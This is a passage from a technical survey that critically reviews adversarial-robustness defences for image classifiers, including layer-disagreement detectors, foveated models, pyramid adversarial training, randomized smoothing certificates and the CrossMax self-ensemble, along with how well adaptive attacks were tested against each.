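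The spatial check kept an AUC near 100% even when the attacker optimized the whole image and up to 50 random squares together. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the huge number of squares the defender might pick. That alone is a weak reason for confidence, because an attacker can draw new squares at every step and average the gradients, as in expectation over transformation. Their attack seems to have used one set of squares throughout. The squares may also make the attack harder in themselves, because a segmentation network uses a pixel's surroundings to label it and each square cuts those surroundings off in a different place, so a perturbation must work in many contexts. But replacing all the labels in a scene is an ambitious goal, and an attacker who only wanted to erase one car would have far fewer labels to keep consistent.

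### Disagreement between layers

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, looked for disagreement between the layers of one network, a signal that some monitors for language models also use. Their premise is that the effect of an adversarial perturbation grows sharply at only a few layers. They tested this on 12 combinations of dataset and network. Harmless edits such as crops and flips set a normal range for each layer. At least one layer amplified the change beyond that range for 87.5% of attacked images, but for only 3.6% of harmlessly edited ones.

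A detector in use has no clean copy of a suspect image, so it can't measure this growth directly. Yun and colleagues instead trained small networks on clean images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last one. If e_k is the squared reconstruction error for layer k, and n layers take part, the recovery score is

$$\mathrm{RT}=\bigl(\log n-H(\mathrm{softmax}(e))\bigr)\,\log\Bigl(\tfrac1n\sum_k e_k\Bigr)$$

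H is the entropy, which is highest when all the errors are equal. The first factor is therefore large when the errors are concentrated in a few layers, and the second is large when the average error is large. For the other score, the detector applies a few learned transformations to the image and measures how much the network's output changes relative to its internal activations. It then converts both scores to a common scale, using clean images as the reference, and adds their squares.

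On CIFAR-10, the combined detector had an AUC of 99.99% on AutoAttack examples made without regard to the detector. The adaptive tests were much harder. In these tests, the defence succeeds if the network classifies the attacked image correctly or the detector rejects it, and images that the network misclassified before the attack are excluded. One attack, Orthogonal-PGD, is designed to fool the classifier and the detector without letting progress on one undo progress on the other. With a budget of 8/255 and a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images, the defence succeeded on 33.7% of images, compared with 13.8% for a 2024 detector and 0% for four older ones.

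Yun and colleagues then attacked both parts with a single objective, using a substitute gradient wherever the detector blocked the real one. Success fell to between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on how much weight the attack gave to evading the detector. The lowest average came at the largest weight they tried, so a larger weight might lower it further. The defence therefore keeps some protection against an informed attacker, but far less than an AUC of 99.99% suggests.

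Combining the detector with an adversarially trained network gave a success rate of 93.3% to 93.6% under the same attack. This isn't comparable with the figures on RobustBench, because here a rejection counts as a success. The attack may also have had difficulty meeting both of its goals, since on nearly all the examples that Yun and colleagues measured, the gradient for fooling the classifier and the one for lowering the recovery score pointed in largely opposite directions. That could mean either that the goals really conflict or that a better optimizer would achieve both.

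### Sharp in one place, blurred elsewhere

The human retina packs its receptors most densely into a small central area, the fovea, and resolution drops towards the edge of the visual field. People make up for this by moving their eyes, which is also part of the inspiration for the stacked inputs of Fort and Lakshminarayanan. Pramod and Deza (2026), in *Foveation*, review how researchers have imitated this arrangement. Some warp the image to enlarge its centre, and some scramble the texture of the outer parts. The simplest method, by Geisler and Perry, builds a Gaussian pyramid and takes each pixel from a coarser level the further it lies from the fixation point, the place where the eye is looking. In the notation of the previous section, where L(p; s) is the image at point p after blur s, the view from fixation point c is roughly

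$$F_c(p)=L\bigl(p;\,s(\lVert p-c\rVert)\bigr)$$

with no blur at c itself and more at greater distances.

For a given fixation point c, this blur is linear, so an attacker can compute exact gradients through it. The perturbation is unchanged near c and its coarse part remains elsewhere, so a single fixation point offers little protection. Using several points could offer more, because the same perturbation would have to work under several patterns of blur. An attacker can still average gradients over randomly chosen points, but needs a substitute gradient if the network chooses the points by a yes-or-no rule.

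Pramod and Deza mostly describe the direction of past results rather than giving robust accuracies. Luo and colleagues reported in 2015 that using several crops of an image reduced the effect of adversarial perturbations. Vuyyuru and colleagues found similar benefits from simulated eye movements, even when they passed gradients through the entire model, an important part of an adaptive test. Jonnalagadda and colleagues found that a foveated transformer was more robust than its uniform counterpart. Results for ordinary recognition are more mixed. Harrington and colleagues found that training networks on images with scrambled outer regions improved object detection but not classification.

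An experiment by Cheung and colleagues suggests another explanation for such benefits. They let a network arrange its own visual field, and it developed a sharp centre and a coarse surround. This network recognised objects under varied conditions better than one with uniform resolution, but the advantage disappeared when the uniform network trained on images at several resolutions. Training at different resolutions may therefore matter more than the shape of the visual field, though the experiment didn't test robustness to attacks.

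In their review, Pramod and Deza argue that foveation does more than save computation. Both have published evidence in favour of foveated models, but they still list foveation's role in producing robust representations as an open hypothesis.

### The 2026 foveated transformer

*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent model. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, represents each as a list of numbers called a token, and passes the tokens through a series of blocks that exchange information between them. In this model, each token has features from three neighbourhoods of increasing size. In every block, a small selector chooses which tokens to process, and the rest skip the block. The model is only loosely foveated, because every position gets the same mixture of scales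 rather than becoming blurrier with distance from a fixation point.

They compared it with DeiT-S, a standard transformer of about the same size, on 100 ImageNet classes, without adversarial training for either. The table gives accuracy at three target shares of tokens kept. The attacks shown have a budget of 8/255, and the last two take ten steps each.

| Test | DeiT-S | All tokens kept | 50% target | 20% target |
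|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.9% | 84.5% | 81.9% | 75.4% |
| One-step attack | 40.7% | 50.9% | 49.4% | 59.2% |
| PGD with automatic step size | 8.9% | 7.1% | 15.2% | 46.7% |
| PGD with momentum | 0.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 16.6% |

Akkaya and colleagues emphasize an average accuracy of 33.3% for the 50% model, compared with 26.3% for DeiT-S. That average covers twelve attacks and a test with random noise, on which both networks score about 75%. Without the noise test, the averages are 29.7% and 22.3%. An attacker can use whichever attack works best, so an average over attacks overstates robust accuracy, which is at most 3.1% for the 50% model at 8/255.

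The model that keeps every token uses the mixed scales without the selector. It averaged 32.5% over the same thirteen tests, so the mixed scales account for most of the 50% model's gain on that measure. They helped much less against the two ten-step attacks in the table. The model did slightly worse than DeiT-S against PGD with automatic step size, and only 1.6 points better against PGD with momentum. The model with the 20% target, which dropped the most tokens, had the highest average (45.9%) and the largest gains against those two attacks. Dropping a token may remove part of the perturbation, but the yes-or-no choice also leaves the attack without a gradient that shows how to change which tokens are kept.

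None of the twelve attacks was adaptive in this respect. All came from a standard software library, and the researchers didn't give them a substitute gradient for the selector, although they had used one to train the model. The 20% model scored 46.7% under one ten-step attack and 16.6% under another with the same budget, so the first missed many adversarial examples. A stronger attack could well lower the 16.6% further.

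### Several scales in the training attack

Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, used several scales to generate training examples instead of checking inputs. In their method, called pyramid adversarial training, the attacked image is

$$x_a=\mathrm{clip}\Bigl(x+\sum_{s\in\{32,16,1\}}m_s\,\delta_s\Bigr)$$

Each δ_s is constant on blocks of s by s pixels and limited to 6/255. Clipping keeps brightness within its normal range. The multipliers m_s are 20, 10 and 1, so the attack can shift a 32-by-32 block by up to 120 brightness steps, but a single pixel by only 6 beyond the shift of its blocks. The reasoning is that large changes to individual pixels can destroy an object, while a large change to a whole region, such as brightening it, usually leaves the object recognisable. The network trains on clean and attacked images together.

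For a mid-sized vision transformer, this raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 79.9% to 81.7%, compared with 80.4% for adversarial training on single pixels. After further training at a higher resolution, the gain over the baseline was 1.82 percentage points. Accuracy on artistic renditions rose from 38.2% to 47.7%, and on sketches from 29.1% to 36.8%. Random perturbations with the same block structure gave only 80.1% on ordinary photographs, so most of the gain came from optimizing the perturbations. The gain also depended on switching off the same random parts of the network for the clean and attacked copies of an image. Without this, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 79.4%, slightly below the baseline.

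These gains are on unusual images rather than attacked ones, and Herrmann and colleagues say explicitly that adversarial robustness wasn't their concern. One of their tests is indirectly relevant to it, though. When they added random noise made only of low frequencies, the pyramid-trained network held up better than the one trained on single-pixel attacks. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker had found that adversarially trained networks were poorly defended against coarse perturbations. Random noise is a weak test, however, so it is still unclear whether pyramid training fixes this weakness.

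## Randomized smoothing, where agreement across noisy copies gives a guarantee

Like several of the earlier defences, randomized smoothing relies on a classifier giving the same answer on altered copies of an image. Here, though, the agreement proves that no perturbation within a certain radius of the image can change the label. Researchers call this guarantee certified robustness, and the radius is the image's certificate.

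The method turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To label an image x, it adds random Gaussian noise to every colour value, runs f on the result, repeats this many times and takes the most common answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\bigl(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\bigr),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each value, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for this method, but their radii were smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can support. Suppose f gives the top class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives x + δ the same label whenever the straight-line (L2) length of δ is less than

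$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. The theorem holds for any f, including a neural network of any size and design.

### Why the theorem holds

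Suppose there are two classes and f labels 90% of the noisy copies of x "cat". An attacker who adds δ to x shifts every noisy copy by δ. The label stays "cat" if f still labels more than half of the shifted copies "cat". We don't know exactly which region of image space f labels "cat", so the proof uses the worst case among regions that contain 90% of the original noisy copies.

The worst region covers 90% of the original cloud and as little as possible of the shifted one, so it consists of the points where the shifted cloud is thinnest relative to the original. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of their densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore everything on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best way to tell two distributions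 apart.

Only one dimension now matters. The flat boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.32 from x, and the attack moves the centre of the cloud towards it by the length of δ. The share of "cat" votes drops to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the worst case, cat's share of the votes falls to 68.5% for a perturbation of length 0.2 and to 50% at length 0.32. With more than two classes, the same argument also limits how fast the runner-up's share can grow, and R is the length at which the runner-up could first tie with the top class.

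The vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because f might have this flat boundary. For a particular f, though, the true radius may be much larger. Cohen and colleagues constructed a smoothed classifier that no perturbation of any size can fool, but the theorem certifies only a tiny radius for it. A small certified radius is therefore not evidence that an adversarial example exists nearby.

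### Blurring the classifier instead of the image

The same Gaussian averaging produces a scale space. Let h_c(x) be 1 where f gives class c and 0 elsewhere. The share of votes for c is

$$\hat h_c(x)=\int h_c(x+\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{-\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2^2/2\sigma^2}}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}}\,d\varepsilon$$

where d is the number of colour values. This is a convolution of the classifier with the noise, which is how *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) defines the method. Image blurring averages brightness over the two dimensions of the picture. Smoothing averages the classifier's decisions over all 3,072 dimensions of the space of CIFAR-10 images, and the vote shares obey the corresponding heat equation with s = σ².

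The difference matters for security because coarse perturbations survive an image blur. Blurring the classifier instead smooths away thin regions of a wrong class near an image, and it limits how quickly the vote can change in every direction, including along coarse patterns. Later work by two other groups showed that a perturbation can change Φ⁻¹(ĥ_c) by at most its length divided by σ, which gives the two-class radius. For example, Φ⁻¹(ĥ_c) is 1.28 when class c has 90% of the vote and 0 when the vote is even, so a perturbation must have a length of at least 1.28σ to make the vote even.

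Smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged because its flat boundary has no fine detail to remove. The certified radius equals the distance from the input to that boundary.

Smoothing also fails if the base classifier fails on noisy images. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 14 on a CIFAR-10 image, more than 40 times the radius of 0.32 in the example. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images.

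### Why a few fixed resolutions are not enough

The proof works because the noisy copies of x and of x + δ come from overlapping distributions. With σ = 0.25 and a perturbation of length 0.1, the two distributions share about 84% of their probability, so f's outputs on one restrict its outputs on the other. The defender can calculate this overlap because the defender chose the noise and the attacker can't change its distribution.

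A fixed set of resized copies has no such overlap. Shrinking an attacked image to 16 by 16, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4 pixels generally gives three inputs that differ from the clean copies, and the output of f could change on all three. Agreement on the clean copies doesn't limit how many outputs change unless the designer separately proves that f changes slowly.

The number of copies matters too. For a large network, nobody can compute p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. Their procedure uses 100 noisy copies to pick a candidate class and then counts its votes on 100,000 fresh copies, so that a lucky first draw can't inflate the count. It calculates a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% probability, and sets p_B to the remainder. If the bound is not above one half, it issues no certificate. Even a unanimous vote proves little when there are few voters:

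| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.8% | none |
| 10 | 50.1% | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 |

Four agreeing resolutions would therefore earn no certificate even if they were independent random draws, which they are not.

Each certificate still has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing the risk takes many more samples. The second claim seems overstated, because with 100,000 unanimous votes, cutting the risk to one in a million lowers the certified radius only from 0.95 to 0.91. Cohen and colleagues also found that their results weren't very sensitive to the level of risk allowed.

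A more practical weakness is that the system may decline to answer. An attacker can make it abstain often by bringing the vote close to even, without ever causing a wrong label.

### What the certificates cover

A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has length 1.74, far outside the radius of 0.32. Certifying that length with σ = 0.25 would require f to err on no more than about two noisy copies in a trillion. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. With σ = 1.0, the 2019 CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 47% of images correctly. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5, meaning the share of images it labelled correctly with a certified radius of at least 1.5, was only 14%.

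At a radius of 1.75, the best classifier tested in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) reached 11.9% certified accuracy, and the best in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reached 8.8%. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score 10% at any radius. So these certificates prove almost nothing useful about the standard budget, for which the best adversarially trained network has about 75% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

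The comparison is a bit unfair to smoothing, because a certificate of 1.74 would also cover attacks that the 8/255 limit forbids, such as switching three colour values from 0 to 1. But if the attacker may change every value, a radius of 0.32 guarantees safety only up to 1.5 brightness steps per value. This mismatch is hard to avoid, since *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) concluded that other noise distributions can't do much better than Gaussian noise when the limit applies to each value.

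Certificates against shorter perturbations have improved. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 37% in 2019. Sun and colleagues measured 52.4% for a later method by Carlini and colleagues. This method removes most of the noise with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) before an ordinary classifier labels the image. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% at radius 0.5.

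The main alternative uses networks whose layers never expand distances, so the margin gives a certificate in a single pass, without sampling error. The best CIFAR-10 network from Hu and colleagues certified 55.8% at radius 0.42, and their best ImageNet network certified 22.4% at radius 1.0. Smoothing still certifies a much larger share on ImageNet at that radius.

Certifying a prediction with randomized smoothing takes a lot of computation. In 2019, a certificate took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. In 2025, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, using a tenth as many samples but much larger networks. A prediction without a certificate is much faster, and in 2019 it took 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph. Researchers have since found ways to use fewer samples on easy images, but *RRISE* (2026) and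 *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) both describe sampling as a major obstacle.

### Certificates and image resolution

Randomized smoothing can use more noise at higher resolution. If a system averages each 2-by-2 block of pixels before classifying, the four independent noise values partly cancel, and their average has half the standard deviation. The system can therefore add twice as much noise at the higher resolution, classify an equally noisy small image, and certify twice the radius. Experiments in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* fit this pattern. The highest noise level tested that still gave the median image a certificate was 0.5 at 32 by 32 pixels, 0.25 at 16 by 16 and 0.12 at 8 by 8.

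The doubled radius gives no added protection when the attacker can change each colour value by up to a fixed amount, such as 8/255. The larger image has four times as many values, so changing them all by that amount also doubles the length of the perturbation.

Splitting the image can do better. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, divided the pixels between two smaller images with no pixel in common, smoothed a classifier on each, and added the vote shares. If the top class has shares of at least p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

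$$R=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)+\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

With σ = 0.25 and each classifier giving the same answer on 90% of its noisy copies, the guaranteed radius is 0.45 instead of 0.32. The attacker has to change each half separately, because altering one leaves the other untouched. This isn't true of coarse and fine copies of the same image. However, each classifier sees only part of the image and may not reach 90%.

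### Combining several noise levels

More noise gives larger certified radii but less accurate answers, so an obvious improvement is to choose the noise level for each image. Early attempts produced invalid certificates because the original proof requires the same noise level at x and x + δ, and the perturbation δ can change which level is chosen.

Jeong and Shin solved this with a cascade. It starts at the highest noise level and accepts the winning class if its share exceeds one half. Otherwise, it moves to the next level down. The certificate has to cover every level visited. Suppose a wrong class gets 45% of the votes at σ = 0.5, so the cascade moves to σ = 0.25, where the right class gets 90%. The second vote alone would certify a radius of 0.32. But the combined certificate is only 0.06, because a perturbation of that length might push the wrong class past one half at the first level,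 and the cascade would then stop and accept it.

Compared with using σ = 1.0 alone, the cascade and some fine-tuning of the denoiser raised accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 30.6% to 72.5%, but raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 only from 12.6% to 14.1%. The main limitation is that the cascade accepts confident mistakes at high noise before it reaches a lower, more accurate noise level.

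Sun and colleagues instead trained a second network to choose the noise level, and smoothed that network as well. Its own certificate gives a radius within which the choice can't change, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. They also checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Their CIFAR-10 results give certified accuracy at five radii:

| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
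|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 only | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| 1.0 only | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Cascade over all three | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% |
| Level chosen per image | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

Choosing a noise level for each image beat the cascade at every radius above zero in the table, but took 22.6 seconds per image compared with 20.2. The single noise level of 0.5 did better than both at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25, even though only the combined systems had extra fine-tuning. Combining levels mainly let one system certify a wider range of radii. It didn't improve results at a radius for which the defender could have picked a good level in advance, because taking the smaller of two radii can only reduce the certified radius.

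Smoothing also works on text, with random deletions in place of Gaussian noise. *AdaptDel* (2025) adapts the deletion rate to the input and certifies labels against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. An ordinary paraphrase can take many such edits, so the certificate may not cover it.

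## The multi-resolution self-ensemble of 2024

Randomized smoothing provides provable robustness, but its useful certificates cover much smaller perturbations than the standard budget of 8/255. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) aimed for robustness at the full budget and relied on tests rather than a proof. Their classifier takes four resolutions of an image as input at once. It is also a self-ensemble, a single network whose intermediate layers each make a prediction. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions and is meant to stop any one from dominating.

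Without adversarial training, the defence scored about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a set of equally small images in 100 classes. The best adversarially trained networks on RobustBench at the time scored 73.7% and 42.7%. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues later attacked a demonstration version of the defence and cut its robust accuracy to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. However, Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks*, measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version.

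### Twelve channels from one image

A CIFAR image has three channels, which are 32 by 32 grids of values for red, green and blue. The defence shrinks the image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges each copy back to 32, and stacks them with a full-resolution copy. The network therefore receives 12 channels instead of 3.

The defence also makes separate random changes to each copy. It shifts the copy by up to 3 pixels in each direction, alters the contrast slightly, moves the colours a little towards or away from grey, and adds noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan give the noise strength as 0.1 of the brightness range in one place and 0.2 in another, or about 26 and 51 brightness steps, compared with the attacker's 8. They add noise to the shrunken copy and again after enlarging it. The first addition matters because a network can average out noise that varies from pixel to pixel. Each noise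 value in a 4-by-4 copy covers an 8-by-8 block after enlargement, so averaging within the block doesn't remove it.

The random shifts imitate microsaccades, which are tiny involuntary eye movements. Microsaccades range from about 2 to 100 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), and the eye can resolve about 1 arcminute at the centre of the visual field. Even the smallest therefore moves the image by at least one "pixel" of the retina. The usual explanation is that these movements keep the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesize that they also make vision more robust, but their experiments test only the artificial shifts.

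Adding noise before classifying resembles randomized smoothing, but the network makes each decision from one noisy stack instead of taking the thousands of votes needed for a robustness certificate. The researchers also suggest that using several resolutions reduces the number of directions in which an attacker can change the image, but the 32-pixel copy still contains every direction, with added noise.

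Most of the experiments start from ResNet152, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet. The researchers replaced its first layer with one that accepts 12 channels and its last layer with one for the new classes, both with random starting weights. They enlarged every channel to 224 by 224 pixels, the size the network expects, and then trained the whole network on ordinary CIFAR images for a few epochs, or passes through the training data.

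### A small learning rate

The result depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In a three-epoch test, robustness was highest at a learning rate of about 0.000033. Networks trained with larger steps could reach good clean accuracy, but only those trained with small steps became much more robust. Robust accuracy peaked early in training and then declined.

So two networks with the same stacked input and similar clean accuracy could have very different robust accuracy. This suggests that the stack alone doesn't force an attacker to succeed at four scales, and that robustness depends heavily on which features the network learns to use. In the linear model from the section on scale space, the preference for coarse features is strongest early in training and can fade later, and the same may be true here. The evidence is limited, because the curves come from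 128 test images and two attacks from AutoAttack. Changes in how well the gradients guided those attacks could have produced a similar pattern.

### Attacks on one layer and their effect on others

The second part of the defence is based on an experiment with a pretrained ResNet152. Fort and Lakshminarayanan froze the network and trained a linear probe on CIFAR-10 at each layer. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the layer's activations for each class. They then attacked 128 images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, to make the final layer predict a chosen wrong class.

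The attacks succeeded at the final layer but only slightly lowered the accuracy of probes on earlier layers, except those very close to the end. The probability of the attacker's chosen class also rose only in the last few layers. If an attack changed the network's output from "dog" to "car", probes in the middle of the network mostly still predicted "dog".

Fort and Lakshminarayanan then used 512 images to attack probes at different depths. Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer but recovered with distance from it. They describe a rough division into early, middle and late layers, with attacks on one group transferring little to the others.

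*NEO-KD* (2023) provides independent measurements of how attacks transfer between a network's exits, which are classifiers at successive depths that let it answer early when time is short. In one adversarially trained network with seven exits, attacks on the last exit fooled that exit on 80% of CIFAR-100 images, the exit before it on 36%, and the other five on 15% to 21%. The success rate of attacks on the first exit fell similarly, from 82% at that exit to 13% at the last. *NEO-KD* treats even this much transfer as a serious weakness, whereas Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw partial transfer as something a defence could exploit.

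Low transfer is weaker evidence for a defence than it looks. An attack on the last layer isn't designed to change the other layers' predictions, so its failure to change them doesn't rule out a perturbation that changes the predictions of every layer.

The *NEO-KD* experiments tested this directly. In the network trained with the researchers' method, attacks on one exit succeeded at a different exit only 20% of the time on average. The researchers first attacked each of the seven exits separately and kept the attempt that did the most damage across all of them, which left an average accuracy of 29.0%. An attack that raised the loss of all seven exits together lowered the average to 22.9%. Perturbations that damaged many exits at once therefore existed, and attacking the exits together found them.

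The evidence about what happens inside the network is also somewhat mixed. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that attacked images produce unusual features at every level. Retraining only the early layers on attacked images made a network much less vulnerable, but retraining only the late layers did not. These results can be consistent with the probe experiment, because a probe's answer shows only which class has the highest score. A perturbation could change an early layer's features without changing that class, and a later layer could then amplify the change. Yun and colleagues found that such changes grow sharply at a few layers. If this explanation is right, the early probes' correct answers don't show that the attack left their layers' features unchanged.

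### CrossMax

The usual way to combine several predictors is to average their scores for each class. An attacker can easily exploit this, since one predictor with an extreme score can outweigh the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan based their alternative, CrossMax, on the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so raising the winning bid doesn't change the price. CrossMax similarly avoids relying on the highest score for a class.

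Suppose three predictors score the classes cat, dog and car, and an attacker has fooled the first one:

| Predictor | Original scores | After subtracting the predictor's maximum | After subtracting each class's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1, 12) | (−10, −11, 0) | (−10, −10, 0) |
| Second | (5, 2, 1) | (0, −3, −4) | (0, −2, −4) |
| Third | (4, 3, 0) | (0, −1, −4) | (0, 0, −4) |

Averaging the original scores gives 3.7 for cat, 2 for dog and 4.3 for car, so it picks car. CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from all the scores for that class, and takes the median for each class. The medians are 0 for cat, −2 for dog and −4 for car, so CrossMax picks cat.

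A plain median of the original scores would also have picked cat. The first subtraction is useful when predictors use different baselines, because adding the same number to all of a predictor's scores doesn't change its own answer but can change the median. For example, three predictors might score cat and car as (10, 9), (1, 0) and (2, 8). Two prefer cat, but the medians are 2 for cat and 8 for car. After the first subtraction, the scores are (0, −1), (0, −1) and (−6, 0), and the median correctly favours cat.

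The second subtraction is harder to justify. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended it to reward a class with consistent support from many predictors over one with a single extreme score. To see what it does, let Z_nc be predictor n's score for class c. The final score Y_c is

$$\hat Z_{nc}=Z_{nc}-\max_{c'}Z_{nc'},\qquad Y_c=\operatorname*{median}_n \hat Z_{nc}-\max_n \hat Z_{nc}$$

After the first subtraction, each predictor's top class has a score of 0. If at least one predictor ranks a class first, the maximum for that class is therefore already 0, and the second subtraction leaves its scores unchanged. The second subtraction raises the scores of the remaining classes, which in the example included only dog.

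This hinders attacks that follow the gradient. While every predictor ranks cat first, cat's final score stays at exactly 0. If the attacker raises car's score equally in all the predictors, car's median and maximum rise by the same amount, so its final score doesn't change either. The combined output doesn't show the attacker's progress until some predictor ranks another class first.

### The ablation

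Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the two subtractions on an ensemble of ten separately trained ResNet18 networks, a smaller version of ResNet152. The budget was 4/255, half the usual size.

| Steps before taking the median | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither subtraction | 4% |
| Predictor maximum only | 4% |
| Class maximum only | 0% |
| Predictor maximum, then class maximum | 22% |
| Class maximum, then predictor maximum | 0% |

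They concluded that the full rule, with the steps in that order, was by far the most robust. At 6/255, its robust accuracy was 17 times that of ordinary averaging on CIFAR-10 and 12 times on CIFAR-100. At 8/255, the robust accuracy of averages and plain medians fell to about zero.

The formula gives a reason to doubt that the increase from 4% to 22% was real. When the simpler rule, with only the first subtraction, gets an attacked image wrong, another class scores higher than the right one. If at least one predictor still ranks the right class first, the second subtraction leaves that class's score unchanged and can only raise the other scores or leave them as they are, so the full rule gets the image wrong too.

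If an image fools the simpler rule, which leaves out the second subtraction, the full rule can correct the error only when no predictor ranks the right class first and no wrong class has a clear majority. An attacker could therefore target the simpler rule and use the same images against the full one. Since the simpler rule resisted attack on only 4% of images, most of the 18-point gain probably came from making adversarial images harder to find. This argument follows from the algebra of CrossMax and doesn't depend on any particular attack.

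The self-ensemble uses the third-highest score in each class instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate than late ones and a median would give them too much influence. This rule is much weaker than requiring all layers to agree. If any three layers rank a wrong class first, that class gets a final score of 0, the highest possible, and the right class can at best tie, even if all the other layers support it.

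The layer ensemble alone had a limited effect. With ordinary single-resolution input, a ResNet152 and a vision transformer lost their robust accuracy at perturbations of around 3/255 when the researchers used only the last layer or averaged the layers. With CrossMax, both models kept some robust accuracy at 5/255, which is still well below the standard budget.

### The original results

For the main tests, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack for randomized defences, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They tested the stacked-input network alone and with three kinds of CrossMax ensemble. One combined the layers of a single network, another combined the network's states after each of the last three epochs of training, and the largest combined three self-ensembles from separate training runs. None of these networks was adversarially trained. The table also includes the lower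 of the two accuracies reported for the individual attacks in the suite.

| Model | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust, as reported | CIFAR-10, lower attack figure | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust, as reported | CIFAR-100, lower attack figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked input only | 89.2% | 41.4% | 21.9% | 65.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| Self-ensemble | 87.1% | 53.1% | 43.8% | 65.7% | 46.3% | 30.1% |
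| Last three epochs | 91.1% | 68.0% | 59.4% | 66.6% | 47.7% | 37.5% |
| Three self-ensembles | 90.2% | 71.9% | 68.8% | 67.7% | 48.2% | 37.3% |

The researchers used small samples, with 512 images for the two CIFAR-100 self-ensemble rows and 128 for everything else in the table. The CIFAR-10 score of 71.9% means 92 correct answers out of 128, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. It was therefore compatible with the leaderboard's best score and with one several places lower.

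A bigger problem is that the reported robust accuracy is higher than the accuracy under either attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe it as the accuracy obtained by feeding the attacked images back into the network. The random changes would differ on this second pass, so the network could correctly label some images that it had misclassified during an attack. The result is a reasonable estimate of how often the network would correctly label an attacked image submitted once. But it isn't comparable with the usual AutoAttack score, which counts an image as misclassified if any attack succeeds.

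By the usual standard, robust accuracy can't exceed the lower of the accuracies measured under attack. The three combined self-ensembles would therefore score at most 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and 37.3% on CIFAR-100, both below the leaderboard's best scores. So the apparent record on CIFAR-100 depended on how the score was calculated, even before anyone designed an attack for this defence.

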